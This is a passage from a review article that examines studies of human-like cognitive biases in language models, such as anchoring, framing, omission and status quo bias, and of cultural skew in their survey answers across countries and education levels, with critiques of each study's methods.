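Later studies tested more biases in more models. Malberg and colleagues built a benchmark of 30,000 tests, covering 30 biases in 200 managerial scenarios. They reported evidence of every bias in at least some of the 20 models they tested. This criterion is lenient, because a bias can meet it even if most models don't show the bias or show the opposite one.

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected about 2.8 million answers from 45 models on eight biases. They wrote 220 scenario templates with psychologists, filled in each one in 25 ways and phrased every result at five levels of detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts. One framing example offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon succeeds 89% of the time, so anyone who picks the second has responded to the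 more positive wording.

Average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%, and larger models tended to give fewer biased answers. More detailed prompts reduced most biases, but they increased overattribution, the habit of explaining behaviour by character rather than circumstances, by up to 8.8%.

These rates are hard to interpret because the study counts biased answers without subtracting the rate under a neutral prompt. A program that chose at random between two options would pick the biased one half the time. A model that leaned in the opposite direction from people would appear resistant to the bias. Some of the study's standards for what counts as bias are also debatable. One example describes a person in overalls and another in dress clothes, and counts it as biased to guess that the one in dress clothes is the therapist and not the electrician. But people dress for their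 jobs, so the clothes are evidence of which job each person has.

#### Signed scores for six biases

Kraishan used a signed bias score, which can distinguish a missing bias from a reversed one. As before, a positive score means that the model's bias is in the same direction as the human bias. Kraishan took five pairs of prompts for each of six biases from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues and ran each prompt ten times on seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

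| Bias | Meaning | Mean score | Models with a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Moving an estimate towards an arbitrary number | +0.163 | 7 of 7 |
| Availability | Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind | −0.035 | 1 of 7 |
| Escalation of commitment | Investing more in a failing project because of what one has already spent | −0.070 | 0 of 7 |
| Confirmation | Favouring evidence that fits what one already believes | −0.139 | 0 of 7 |
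| Framing | Choosing differently when the wording changes | −0.336 | 0 of 7 |
| Loss aversion | Giving a loss more weight than an equal gain | −0.586 | 0 of 7 |

Only the scores for anchoring and framing were reliably different from zero across items. Loss aversion had the largest average, but scores on its five items varied so much that the 95% confidence interval included zero (−0.914 to +0.031).

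Kraishan suggests that training models to give "rational" answers may have taught them to maximize expected value, which would produce negative scores on the loss-aversion items. If so, the two versions of each item cannot be equivalent, because a consistent maximizer would answer equivalent questions the same way. The negative scores would then reflect a real difference between the questions rather than a bias.

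The study's main purpose was to test whether reasoning reduces bias. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce it in any model, and reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered directly. The reasoning models' scores were 0.031 larger in absolute value on average, a difference within the range of chance. The clearest test was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose average reasoning length rose from zero to about 620 tokens as Kraishan raised the reasoning limit. Its signed score moved slightly further from the human direction.

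A one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the average anchoring score on all five items. The reduction was 0.015, about a tenth of the original effect, and narrowly missed statistical significance.

Kraishan's results conflict with those of Malberg and colleagues, even though both studies used items from the same benchmark. Kraishan tested newer models, used only a small sample of the items, and averaged ten answers per prompt, where the earlier study scored single answers. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, and the data cannot show which.

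### Framing in advice and group decisions

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested framing in questions about health, money, careers and legal rights. They wrote 240 scenarios in which someone is considering an important step, such as a treatment or an investment. Each scenario had 12 versions, which combined four probabilities of success with three wordings. The gain wording might give an 80% chance of success, and the loss wording a 20% chance of not succeeding. The third wording was meant to be neutral. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to each of the 2,880 prompts.

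The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons, or 32.4%. It changed directly between "yes" and "no" in only 42. The most common change, in 1,301 comparisons, was from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording. In another 681, "yes" became "uncertain". These two shifts account for 92% of the changes, so when the advice changed, the loss wording nearly always made it less favourable. Rates of change for individual models ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33.4%.

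Random variation does not explain the effect. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational prompts, answers differed much more between the two wordings than between repeated runs of the same wording. Converting the probabilities to a standard form reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%.

These results may differ from Kraishan's reversed framing effect because the tasks differ. Psychologists distinguish between framing the outcomes of a risky choice, as in the disease problem, and describing one feature of an option favourably or unfavourably. People generally prefer an operation with an 80% success rate to one with a 20% failure rate, and the models' responses in Zhang and colleagues' study shifted in the same direction. Kraishan, by contrast, describes the effect expected in humans as a change in willingness to take risks. The same models could plausibly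 show a human-like effect when the wording describes a single feature of an option and a reversed effect in risky choices.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, three human annotators rated the models' answers and judged that responses to the loss wording presented more risk (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale). The researchers did not ask people to make the same decisions, so the study establishes the direction of the effect but not whether it is larger or smaller than in people.

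#### A vote on survival

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Wang and Zhang told 82 models that every living person must choose A or B. Those who choose A always survive, and those who choose B die unless enough others also choose B. One prompt began by guaranteeing that A is safe. The other began with what happens to the group: if most people choose A, those who chose B die, and if most choose B, everyone survives. Each model was run 20 times on each prompt. Models chose B in 4.3% of runs with the first prompt and 68.8% with the second.

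The size of the shift varied widely between families. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models went only from 25% to 35%.

Wang and Zhang call the prompts logically equivalent, which is true except that the second does not cover an exact tie. More importantly, the first prompt states that A guarantees survival, whereas the second leaves the reader to infer it, so part of the shift could come from models that failed to make the inference. The study also has no human answers for comparison, so the effect cannot be called human-like or exaggerated. It did not include a condition in which the models could communicate, so it does not test Wang and Zhang's hypothesis that isolation makes framing effects stronger.

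#### Questions that suggest an answer

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) uses "framing" for a question that names a possible answer. In one example, somebody wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local shop has closed, and the right label for the problem is "courts". A model may correctly answer yes to "Is this a courts question?" but also answer yes to "This is not a courts question, correct?" Kim and colleagues tested nine open models on such questions and counted a case as correct only if the model answered every version correctly. By this standard, models with high average accuracy could score close to zero.

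That standard is very strict. Each case with yes-or-no questions has more than 50 versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would answer 54 versions correctly in only about 6% of cases. A score near zero therefore shows that a model is inconsistent, but comparing the suggestive wordings with one another is a better test of whether the framing is responsible.

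Real news text also produces framing effects. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) rated the framing of 63,926 Chinese headlines on a five-level scale. In a linked experiment, a headline's framing changed how misleading and how severe models from four families judged it to be. The experiment measured judgements rather than choices, and its results do not show whether human readers would respond by the same amount.

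### Inaction and the status quo

Huang and colleagues define omission bias as a tendency to judge harm from doing nothing less harshly than equal harm from acting. Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of affairs. The two usually favor the same choice, because keeping things as they are usually requires no action, but they conflict when action is needed, for instance when a subscription will lapse unless the customer renews it.

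*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) is one of the few studies of bias in models that include human answers to the same questions. Its first experiment compared language models with a representative sample of 285 people in the US on 22 dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, and the models' answers to these were more altruistic than people's. Others set the best overall outcome against a moral rule, and on these the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

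The second experiment, with 474 people, found the same omission bias and also a bias towards answering "no". Most of the models could give opposite advice about the same dilemma when the researchers reversed the question. The third experiment, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts from the forum site Reddit and asked whether somebody was wrong to do something or wrong not to do it. The average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models, according to the technology news site 404 Media. A fourth experiment suggested that both biases probably come from fine-tuning the models for use as chatbots.

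Reversing the question is important because a habit of saying no can look like omission bias when every question asks "Should I act?" Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing only the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could also alter models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgements no longer stood.

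#### Advice on existing and new policies

Wynes, Shah and Milardović published *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* in *Environmental Research Communications* in 2026. The controlled part of their study concerned policies that involve a trade-off with climate goals. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), the researchers combined four topics, three user roles and two phrasings into 24 scenarios. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each plan once as new and once as already in place. They gave the resulting 4,800 prompts to six chatbots.

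One prompt is about whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but also advised against repealing it when it was already policy. Across all the scenarios, chatbots favoured going ahead with a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% of the time when it was new.

ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times as high for existing plans. The two overall percentages give a smaller odds ratio, (70/30)/(34/66), or about 4.5. The higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios.

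It is less clear that the chatbots were making an error. An existing policy has already passed some decision process, and repealing it has drawbacks, so a sensible adviser might ask for stronger reasons to end a policy than to keep it. A bias towards "no" could also contribute, since a model that answered "no" both to introducing the pause in the turbine example and to repealing it would show this pattern. The study did not compare the chatbots with people on these dilemmas.

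The wider set of questions gave mixed results. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, a finding the researchers call tentative. They found no strong sign of status quo bias in advice on recipes or home heating. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than in Canada, but less often in both countries than people were already buying them. This suggests that the advice lags behind the market, which is different from favouring what the individual user already has.

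### Human-like, exaggerated, absent or reversed

The table below sorts the clearest findings into four classes. A bias counts as human-like if it has the same direction as in people, and as exaggerated if it is also larger than in people who answered the same questions.

| Class | Finding | Source | People answered the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | Intuitive errors in intermediate GPT-3 models | *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* | Yes |
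| Human-like | Anchoring | Kraishan | No |
| Human-like | Less favourable advice after a loss wording | Zhang and colleagues | No |
| Human-like | Preference for existing policies | ScholarPeer | No |
| Exaggerated | Omission bias in moral dilemmas | Cheung and colleagues | Yes |
| Absent | Intuitive errors in ChatGPT and GPT-4 | *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* | Yes |
| Absent | Availability | Kraishan | No |
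| Reversed | Framing of managerial choices | Kraishan | No |
| Reversed, but not reliably across items | Loss aversion, confirmation, escalation of commitment | Kraishan | No |

Some of the results classed as human-like might actually be exaggerated, because the two can't be distinguished without human participants for comparison. Framing effects are human-like in some results and reversed in others, so framing is too broad a category for a general conclusion.

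Reporting only the biases that models share with humans would be misleading. In Kraishan's data, all seven models showed a strong, human-like anchoring effect, but none of the other five biases ran in the human direction overall. The average signed score across all six biases was negative for every model.

Lists of biases drawn from human psychology also omit biases that people barely have. Cheung and colleagues found the models' bias towards "no" by reversing the questions, rather than by testing for a known human bias. Kraishan similarly advises against using the familiar catalogue of human biases as a checklist. An auditor who checks only whether a model responds to framing as people do will conclude that it does not, and may miss an equally large effect in the opposite direction.

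### How far human biases depend on the experiment

The human result used for comparison is also open to interpretation. In the disease problem, programme A is described as saving 200 people, with no mention of the other 400. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Under that reading A is better than C, so it is reasonable to choose differently between the two framings. David Mandel tested this in *Do framing effects reveal irrational choice?* (2014). The framing effect disappeared when the wording made clear that the numbers were exact, and returned when it said "at least". Most participants read the standard wording as "at least".

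This makes it hard to choose a standard for judging language models. A model that reads the numbers as exact and chooses consistently lacks the usual human bias, but it may differ from people only in how it interprets the sentence. If the prompt said "exactly 200", people and models might both be consistent.

Human framing effects can also depend on people's knowledge of the topic. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports 2,400 human judgements of claims that had been reworded, for example in an emotional style or with an appeal to prestige. The wording affected how often people accepted false claims, but only among those who said they knew the topic well. It had no reliable effect on acceptance of true claims. A model that shows no framing effect on obscure topics would therefore match these participants, although a simple checklist would record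 the bias as absent.

Researchers also tend to choose tasks that have worked before. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) uses three scenarios about budgets, investments and jobs from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's original work on status quo bias. The researchers picked them because they had produced a consistent bias in both the original experiments and a 2021 replication. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can imitate a known effect, but it shows little about how often people have the bias in general.

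Even a robust human bias can be worth keeping in a model. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's mental shortcuts work well in many circumstances, and that one could decide whether a model should have a given bias by how well it performs in practice. By that test, whether a model should prefer the status quo would depend on the subject. Wynes, quoted by the University of Waterloo, thinks this preference might serve users well in proven medical advice but not in climate advice, "where we really do need change".

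## Which countries and social groups model answers resemble

Most studies of cultural skew, both early and recent, have found that models' answers resemble those of people in Western countries. But Western countries are also richer and better educated than most others, so the resemblance could be due to wealth or education as well as culture.

### Measuring the distance between a model and a population

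A survey shows what share of a country's respondents chose each answer. A model's answer can change from run to run, so researchers ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. They then calculate the distance between the model's shares and each country's, average it over all the questions, and rank the countries by that average.

Suppose a survey asks how much confidence people have in the police, and a model answers it 100 times. The numbers are invented.

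| Answer | Model | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Quite a lot | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Not very much | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| None at all | 0% | 0% | 40% |

A simple measure is total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. The model's answers would match country A's if 40% of them moved from "quite a lot" to "a great deal", and country B's if 40% moved from "quite a lot" to "none at all". The distance is 0.4 in both cases.

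Yet country B seems less like the model, because "none at all" is further from "quite a lot" than "a great deal" is. Wasserstein distance accounts for this by multiplying each share by the number of steps it moves. Dividing by the three steps between the ends of the scale gives a distance of 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.13, for A and 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27, for B. Jensen–Shannon divergence, another common measure, compares the model's column and the country's column with the average of the two. It ignores the order of the answers and comes to about 0.25 for both countries.

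In two influential early studies, Santurkar and colleagues used Wasserstein distance and Durmus and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence, according to *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026). In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) use Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and total variation distance for unordered ones.

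These distances are hard to interpret when people's answers vary and the model's do not. If half a country chose one end of a scale and half chose the other, a model that always gave the same answer would have a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 from that country, whichever answer it gave. This happens in practice, because models' answers vary much less than people's. Part of the distance between a model and a country can therefore come from the model giving uniform answers rather than from its answers being closer to another country's.

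### *Which Humans?*

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) argued that psychology varies too much between societies for researchers to compare language models with "humans" in general, as they routinely did by then. The team tested which societies OpenAI's GPT resembled by comparing its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations who took part in the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They sampled 1,000 GPT answers to each question, roughly the size of a national sample, and had 262 variables left after cleaning the data.

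GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay. The next closest group was Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Answers from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were the furthest from GPT's.

For their main analysis, Atari and colleagues first correlated GPT's answers with each nation's average answers across all the variables, which gave every nation a similarity score. They then compared these scores with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 of the nations. The correlation was −0.70, so GPT's answers tended to be less similar to those of nations culturally further from the United States. The paper's abstract links this figure to cognitive tasks, but it comes from the survey questions.

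The similarity scores also rose with economic development. They had a correlation of 0.85 with both the United Nations' Human Development Index and the logarithm of income per person, and 0.69 with the share of people who use the internet. The first two correlations are stronger than the one with cultural distance. The data therefore fit the description "GPT resembles developed countries" at least as well as "GPT resembles countries culturally similar to the United States".

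GPT also differed from every nation in some ways. The researchers used principal components analysis, which condenses many variables into a few composite dimensions, ordered by how much variation they capture. GPT was again near the WEIRD countries on the first two components, which covered 34.3% of the variation, but it was an outlier on the third and fourth. A model's answers can therefore be closer to those of Americans than to those of any other nation without being very similar to them.

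Another test, the triad task, measured thinking style. A person reads three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picks the two that are most closely related. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. People in WEIRD societies more often pair words by category. The researchers gave GPT 20 triads 1,100 times and compared its answers with those of 31 human populations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

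The self-description task normally asks people to complete sentences that begin "I am". WEIRD participants tend to name personal traits, while others more often name family ties and social roles. Atari and colleagues asked GPT, again 1,100 times, for ten ways "an average person" might complete the sentence. It mostly produced personal traits, which matches how a minority of the world's population describe themselves. Because the prompt asked about an average person, the result shows how GPT describes people in general, not how it describes itself.

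These results established a method and a hypothesis, but they all come from one model family in 2023, so they could not show whether language models in general have this skew.

### Other early measurements

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models with social groups inside the United States. According to *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), the study found that models disproportionately resembled people who are left-leaning, educated and wealthy. A model described as "close to the United States" may therefore be close to only some Americans.

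In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus and colleagues built a set of questions from the World Values Survey and from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Models' answers differed from those of some populations even when the prompt named the country whose opinions the model should represent.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao and colleagues, 2024) placed 107 countries and five GPT models on a map of cultural values by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. All five models landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. One axis of the map runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. The other runs from traditional and religious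 values to secular ones. A country's position depends on its average answers to ten questions, on topics such as happiness, trust in people, the importance of God, abortion and national pride.

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated this exercise in 2026 with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused to answer some of the questions and so had no position on the map. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half. Their average position was only 0.39 map units from the average that Tao and colleagues reported for GPT models.

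The individual positions were much more scattered. On the self-expression axis, GPT-4o scored 3.66 and GPT-4o-mini 6.05, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.28 and Google's small Gemma2-2B 0.88. Two small Qwen models had secular scores too high to fit on the plotted map. The replication supports a general lean towards self-expression, which covers half the map, but not the more specific claim that each model belongs next to Protestant Europe. Changing only the prompt's tone could move a model by as much as 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries.

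### The five parts of "WEIRD"

"WEIRD" combines five characteristics, and a model could follow some of them more closely than others. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested them separately. They gave World Values Survey questions to five models and ranked the survey's countries by how similar their answers were to each model's, using a measure based on Jensen–Shannon divergence. They also ranked the countries on each characteristic:

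- *Western*: the political scientist Samuel Huntington's classification of civilizations
- *Educated*: average years of schooling
- *Industrialized*: an index of industrial performance
- *Rich*: national income per person
- *Democratic*: a score for political rights from the organization Freedom House

Kendall's rank correlation measures how well two such rankings agree. It is the share of all country pairs that the rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a value of 0.42 means that the rankings agree on 71% of pairs and disagree on 29%.

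| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Educated | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Industrialized | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Rich | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Democratic | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In every model, similarity to a country's answers correlated most strongly with the country's political rights and only weakly with its industry and income. BLOOM, whose training data covered 46 human languages, had the weakest skew overall. Democratic countries also tend to be richer, more Western and better schooled, so these figures do not isolate the effect of any one characteristic. The models are now old, and their successors may show a different pattern.

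Zhou and colleagues also asked whether a less WEIRD model is more likely to endorse views that conflict with human rights. BLOOM and some other models agreed, for example, that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The violation rate was 11.9% for GPT-4, 13.9% for GPT-3.5, 14.0% for Qwen, 14.7% for Llama-3 and 15.6% for BLOOM.

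The researchers conclude that cultural variety in a model's answers comes with a greater risk of discriminatory views. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-3.5 was the most WEIRD model and BLOOM the least, but their violation rates differ by less than two percentage points. When the judges used the human rights declaration of the Southeast Asian nations instead, GPT-3.5 had the highest rate, at 16.7%, and BLOOM's was 14.2%. All three judges, BLOOM, GPT-4 and Qwen, were also among the models tested. The judges agreed with a human check on 91% of 150 answers, but if about 14% of answers are violations, a judge that never reported a violation would be right about 86% of the time.

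### Newer models without a persona

Many researchers instruct the model to answer as some kind of person, which can affect the result. Nguyen and Ahmad's prompts began "You are a human being". In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), the answers models gave as a "typical person" fell among those of Catholic European countries, not Protestant ones. Researchers have to leave out such instructions to find a model's default position.

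In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) compared eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, with national cultures. They used a 24-question survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores a culture on six dimensions, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. They calculated the distance between a model and a country by adding up the differences on all six dimensions.

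Five of the eight models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek V3.1 was the nearest, with a total distance of 52, or about 9 points per dimension. GPT-5's total was 87 and Claude Opus 4's was 114. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any country.

Luther and Brown compared the models with only six countries: China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States, so a model that was closest to the United States might have been closer still to Canada or Denmark. The scores also include a constant that centres each dimension at 50, so the distances depend partly on how the researchers set it. The study still shows that a developer's home country does not reliably predict a model's answers. The two DeepSeek models come from China, but their answers were further from China's scores than from those of any other country tested. The Chinese models that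 Nguyen and Ahmad tested also fell in the self-expression half of the map.

Wedgwood and colleagues asked four models (Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) 101 questions from the World Values Survey. With plain English prompts that named no country, the models' average distance from the human answers ranged from about 0.31 for Claude and Qwen to 0.36 for Gemini, on a scale from 0 to 1. The human answers came from interviews in seven languages, so these averages do not identify a nearest country. Some distance was also unavoidable because the study compared a model's single answer with a spread of human answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), which used the same survey, found that models matched only a few countries well.

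#### Outside the range of countries

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, supports the earlier idea that models are outliers. It compared 106 models with 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and achievement. Most of the models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other (at most 0.484). About 92% of the gap, measured in squared distance, came from a difference in average answers and the rest from a difference in spread.

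This comparison is with national averages, so it doesn't show that the models' values are beyond anything found in people. Averaging thousands of people cancels out individual differences, so countries end up close together. In the same study, the average distance between people was 0.527, larger than the largest distance between countries, so a typical individual could also be an "outlier" by this standard. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.608 from the worldwide human average, only 15% more than the average distance between people. GPT-5 (0.974) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.505) were much further out, so their unusual position is harder to explain this way.

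The method may also have pushed the models' answers outwards. Each model answered in 625 invented scenarios that varied factors such as economic pressure and social hierarchy, while the survey's respondents answered as themselves in their ordinary lives. The result therefore doesn't cleanly measure the models' default answers.

#### Differences within a country

National averages hide disagreement within a country. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests to a chatbot and chose their favourite reply from a set that included secular and traditional versions, or some versions that stressed self-expression and others that stressed security. Preferences varied widely within every country and centred on the balanced replies.

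The researchers then had 21 models write their own replies to the same requests in English. Nearly all of the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive region, which contained only 41% of the human scores. Preferring a certain kind of reply is not the same as holding a personal value, but the result suggests that many Americans would find a model's replies more secular or more individualistic than they would like, even if the United States is the country the model most resembles.

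### Country and social position in Europe

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) examines which people within a country models resemble most. It uses the European Social Survey, in which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel answered questions between 2023 and 2024. The survey records details such as education, income, occupation and religion. The researchers put 47 of its questions to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They asked each question 20 times in English, with no persona or system prompt, and took the most common answer.

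Their alignment score compares the model with one person at a time. If a person gives answer aₚ and the model gives answer aₘ on a scale with R options, the score is

alignment = 1 − |aₚ − aₘ| / R

If the person chooses 4 on a five-point scale and the model chooses 2, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The researchers averaged these scores over the questions that all ten models answered, and then over the people in each group.

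The overall scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7, but a higher score does not necessarily mean more human-like opinions. On an 11-point scale, a midpoint answer scores at least 0.55 (1 − 5/11) against any person's answer, while an answer at either end can score as low as 0.09. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the two highest scores, often chose midpoints. Comparisons between groups of people are more informative because the model stays the same.

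The table gives some of these differences, averaged over the ten models. The last column converts each one into points on an 11-point scale.

| Higher alignment | Lower alignment | Difference in score | Points on an 11-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Bulgaria | 0.090 | 1.0 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 | 0.6 |
| People most comfortable on their income | People least comfortable on their income | 0.039 | 0.4 |
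| Women | Men | 0.010 | 0.1 |

The largest difference was between countries. The models' answers were closest to those of people in Scandinavia and central Europe, and furthest from those of people in some Balkan and Baltic countries. They were also closer to the answers of people with more education, with a noticeable jump between a master's degree and a doctorate. White-collar workers, less religious people and people interested in politics also resembled the models more than average.

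Some results do not fit the picture of a privileged urban elite. People on farms and in the countryside scored higher than people in big cities. Heavy internet users scored above average, as one might expect if they wrote much of the training text, but so did people who spent little or no time online.

Wightman and colleagues suggest that a few topics may explain much of the pattern. Several questions were about gender equality and gay rights, and most of the models either gave egalitarian answers to these or refused to answer. People with traditional views on these topics would then have lower scores, and such views are more common in some religious groups and countries.

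#### How much each factor explains

Country and social position overlap, since some countries have more graduates or more religious people than others. The researchers therefore tested how well each could predict an individual's alignment score. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation, depending on the model, which was at least as much as all 15 social characteristics together. Using both was clearly better than using either alone, and explained from 28% of the variation for DeepSeek V4 to 43% for Claude Opus 4.7.

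The relative importance of country and social characteristics depended on the questions. The survey includes 21 short descriptions of people, such as someone who values a certain trait, and asks respondents how similar they are to each. On these more abstract questions, country explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium 3.5, and social characteristics mattered relatively more. Country remained far more important than social characteristics only for Claude Opus 4.6. National differences in alignment may come largely from positions on public issues, which depend on a country's politics and media, and less from basic personal values.

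### Western or educated?

In many countries, people with more education answer surveys more like Westerners do. White and Muthukrishna (2026), in *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, analysed the World Values Survey answers of 268,992 people in 95 countries. They measured cultural distance with an index adapted from genetics, which compares the differences between two groups with the differences within each. More educated people were closer to the English-speaking countries and Western Europe, but not significantly closer to China, Russia or India.

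In 70% of the countries, highly educated people were significantly closer to the United States than less educated people were, according to LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026). Russians with little schooling, for instance, were very distant from Americans, but Russian graduates were much closer. Income and self-reported social status did not show the same pattern.

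Any study that ranks countries by their similarity to a model can mistake the influence of education for that of Western culture. A model whose answers resembled those of educated people everywhere would seem Western, both because Western countries have more educated people and because educated people elsewhere lean towards Western values. The correlation that Atari and colleagues found between similarity and the Human Development Index can't separate the two explanations, since the index includes schooling. Zhou and colleagues measured schooling separately, but only as a national average.

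The human comparison groups can also be unrepresentative of their countries. In Atari and colleagues' triad task, nearly all the human participants took the test on a research website. If these volunteers were better educated than other people in their countries, the samples would understate how much the countries differ, and GPT would seem closer to some non-Western populations than it is.

An invented example shows how to separate the two explanations. Suppose that in every country a model has an alignment score of 0.70 with graduates and 0.60 with everyone else. If half the people in country A and a fifth of those in country B are graduates, the national averages are 0.65 and 0.62. A's average is higher only because A has a larger share of graduates. If researchers reweight both samples so that 35% of each are graduates, both averages become 0.635 and the difference disappears.

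Wightman and colleagues applied this kind of reweighting to their European data, giving each country's sample approximately the same mix of education, income, religion and the other social characteristics. The differences between countries barely changed. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the national averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. The largest reduction, for Mistral Large, was from 0.0168 to 0.0143. So in Europe, having more graduates does not explain why the models are closer to certain countries.

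Education still matters within countries, so the evidence favours two partly separate skews, one by country and one by education. The skew towards people with higher incomes is less certain. Wightman and colleagues compared income groups without adjusting for education, and White and Muthukrishna found no general link between income and Western values. Model answers could therefore seem to resemble those of richer people partly because they resemble those of educated people, who tend to earn more.

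Europe is also a limited place to test the idea, since most of its countries are WEIRD by global standards and education may have different effects elsewhere. *Can education change the world?*, a study of 139,991 people in 96 national samples, concludes that education amplifies the differences in liberal values between developed and developing countries. This is compatible with White and Muthukrishna's finding if education moves people in the same direction everywhere but further in developed countries. Graduates in Kenya and Canada would then differ from each other more than less educated Kenyans and Canadians do.

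A more decisive test would compare a model's answers with those of Kenyan graduates and of Canadians who left school early. Education would be the better explanation if the answers were closer to those of the Kenyan graduates, and country would be if they were closer to those of the Canadians. Wightman and colleagues recommend extending their analysis to regional surveys such as the Afrobarometer and the Latinobarómetro, which would allow such comparisons.

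## Whether a model's survey answers express an opinion

Comparing a model's survey answers with those of a country's population assumes that the model's answers depend on the content of the questions. If they depend instead on which option comes first or how the prompt is phrased, the comparison partly measures the effects of option order and phrasing.

A model's answer counts as a stable opinion here if it passes four tests:

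- *Reordered options*: the model chooses the same answer when that answer moves from first place to last.
- *Rewording*: it gives the same answer to a question with different words and the same meaning.
- *Free-form asking*: an essay on the subject takes the same side as the multiple-choice answer.
- *Related questions*: answers to different questions on one topic fit together. This test allows some variation, since a person can find euthanasia morally acceptable and still not want it legal.

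An opinion in this sense is a pattern in the answers and does not require the model to believe anything. Order and wording affect people's answers too, so people do not pass the tests perfectly. It is more useful to check whether a model's answers change more than people's do, and whether they change by more than the difference between the groups the model supposedly resembles.

### How a preference for option A can look like politics

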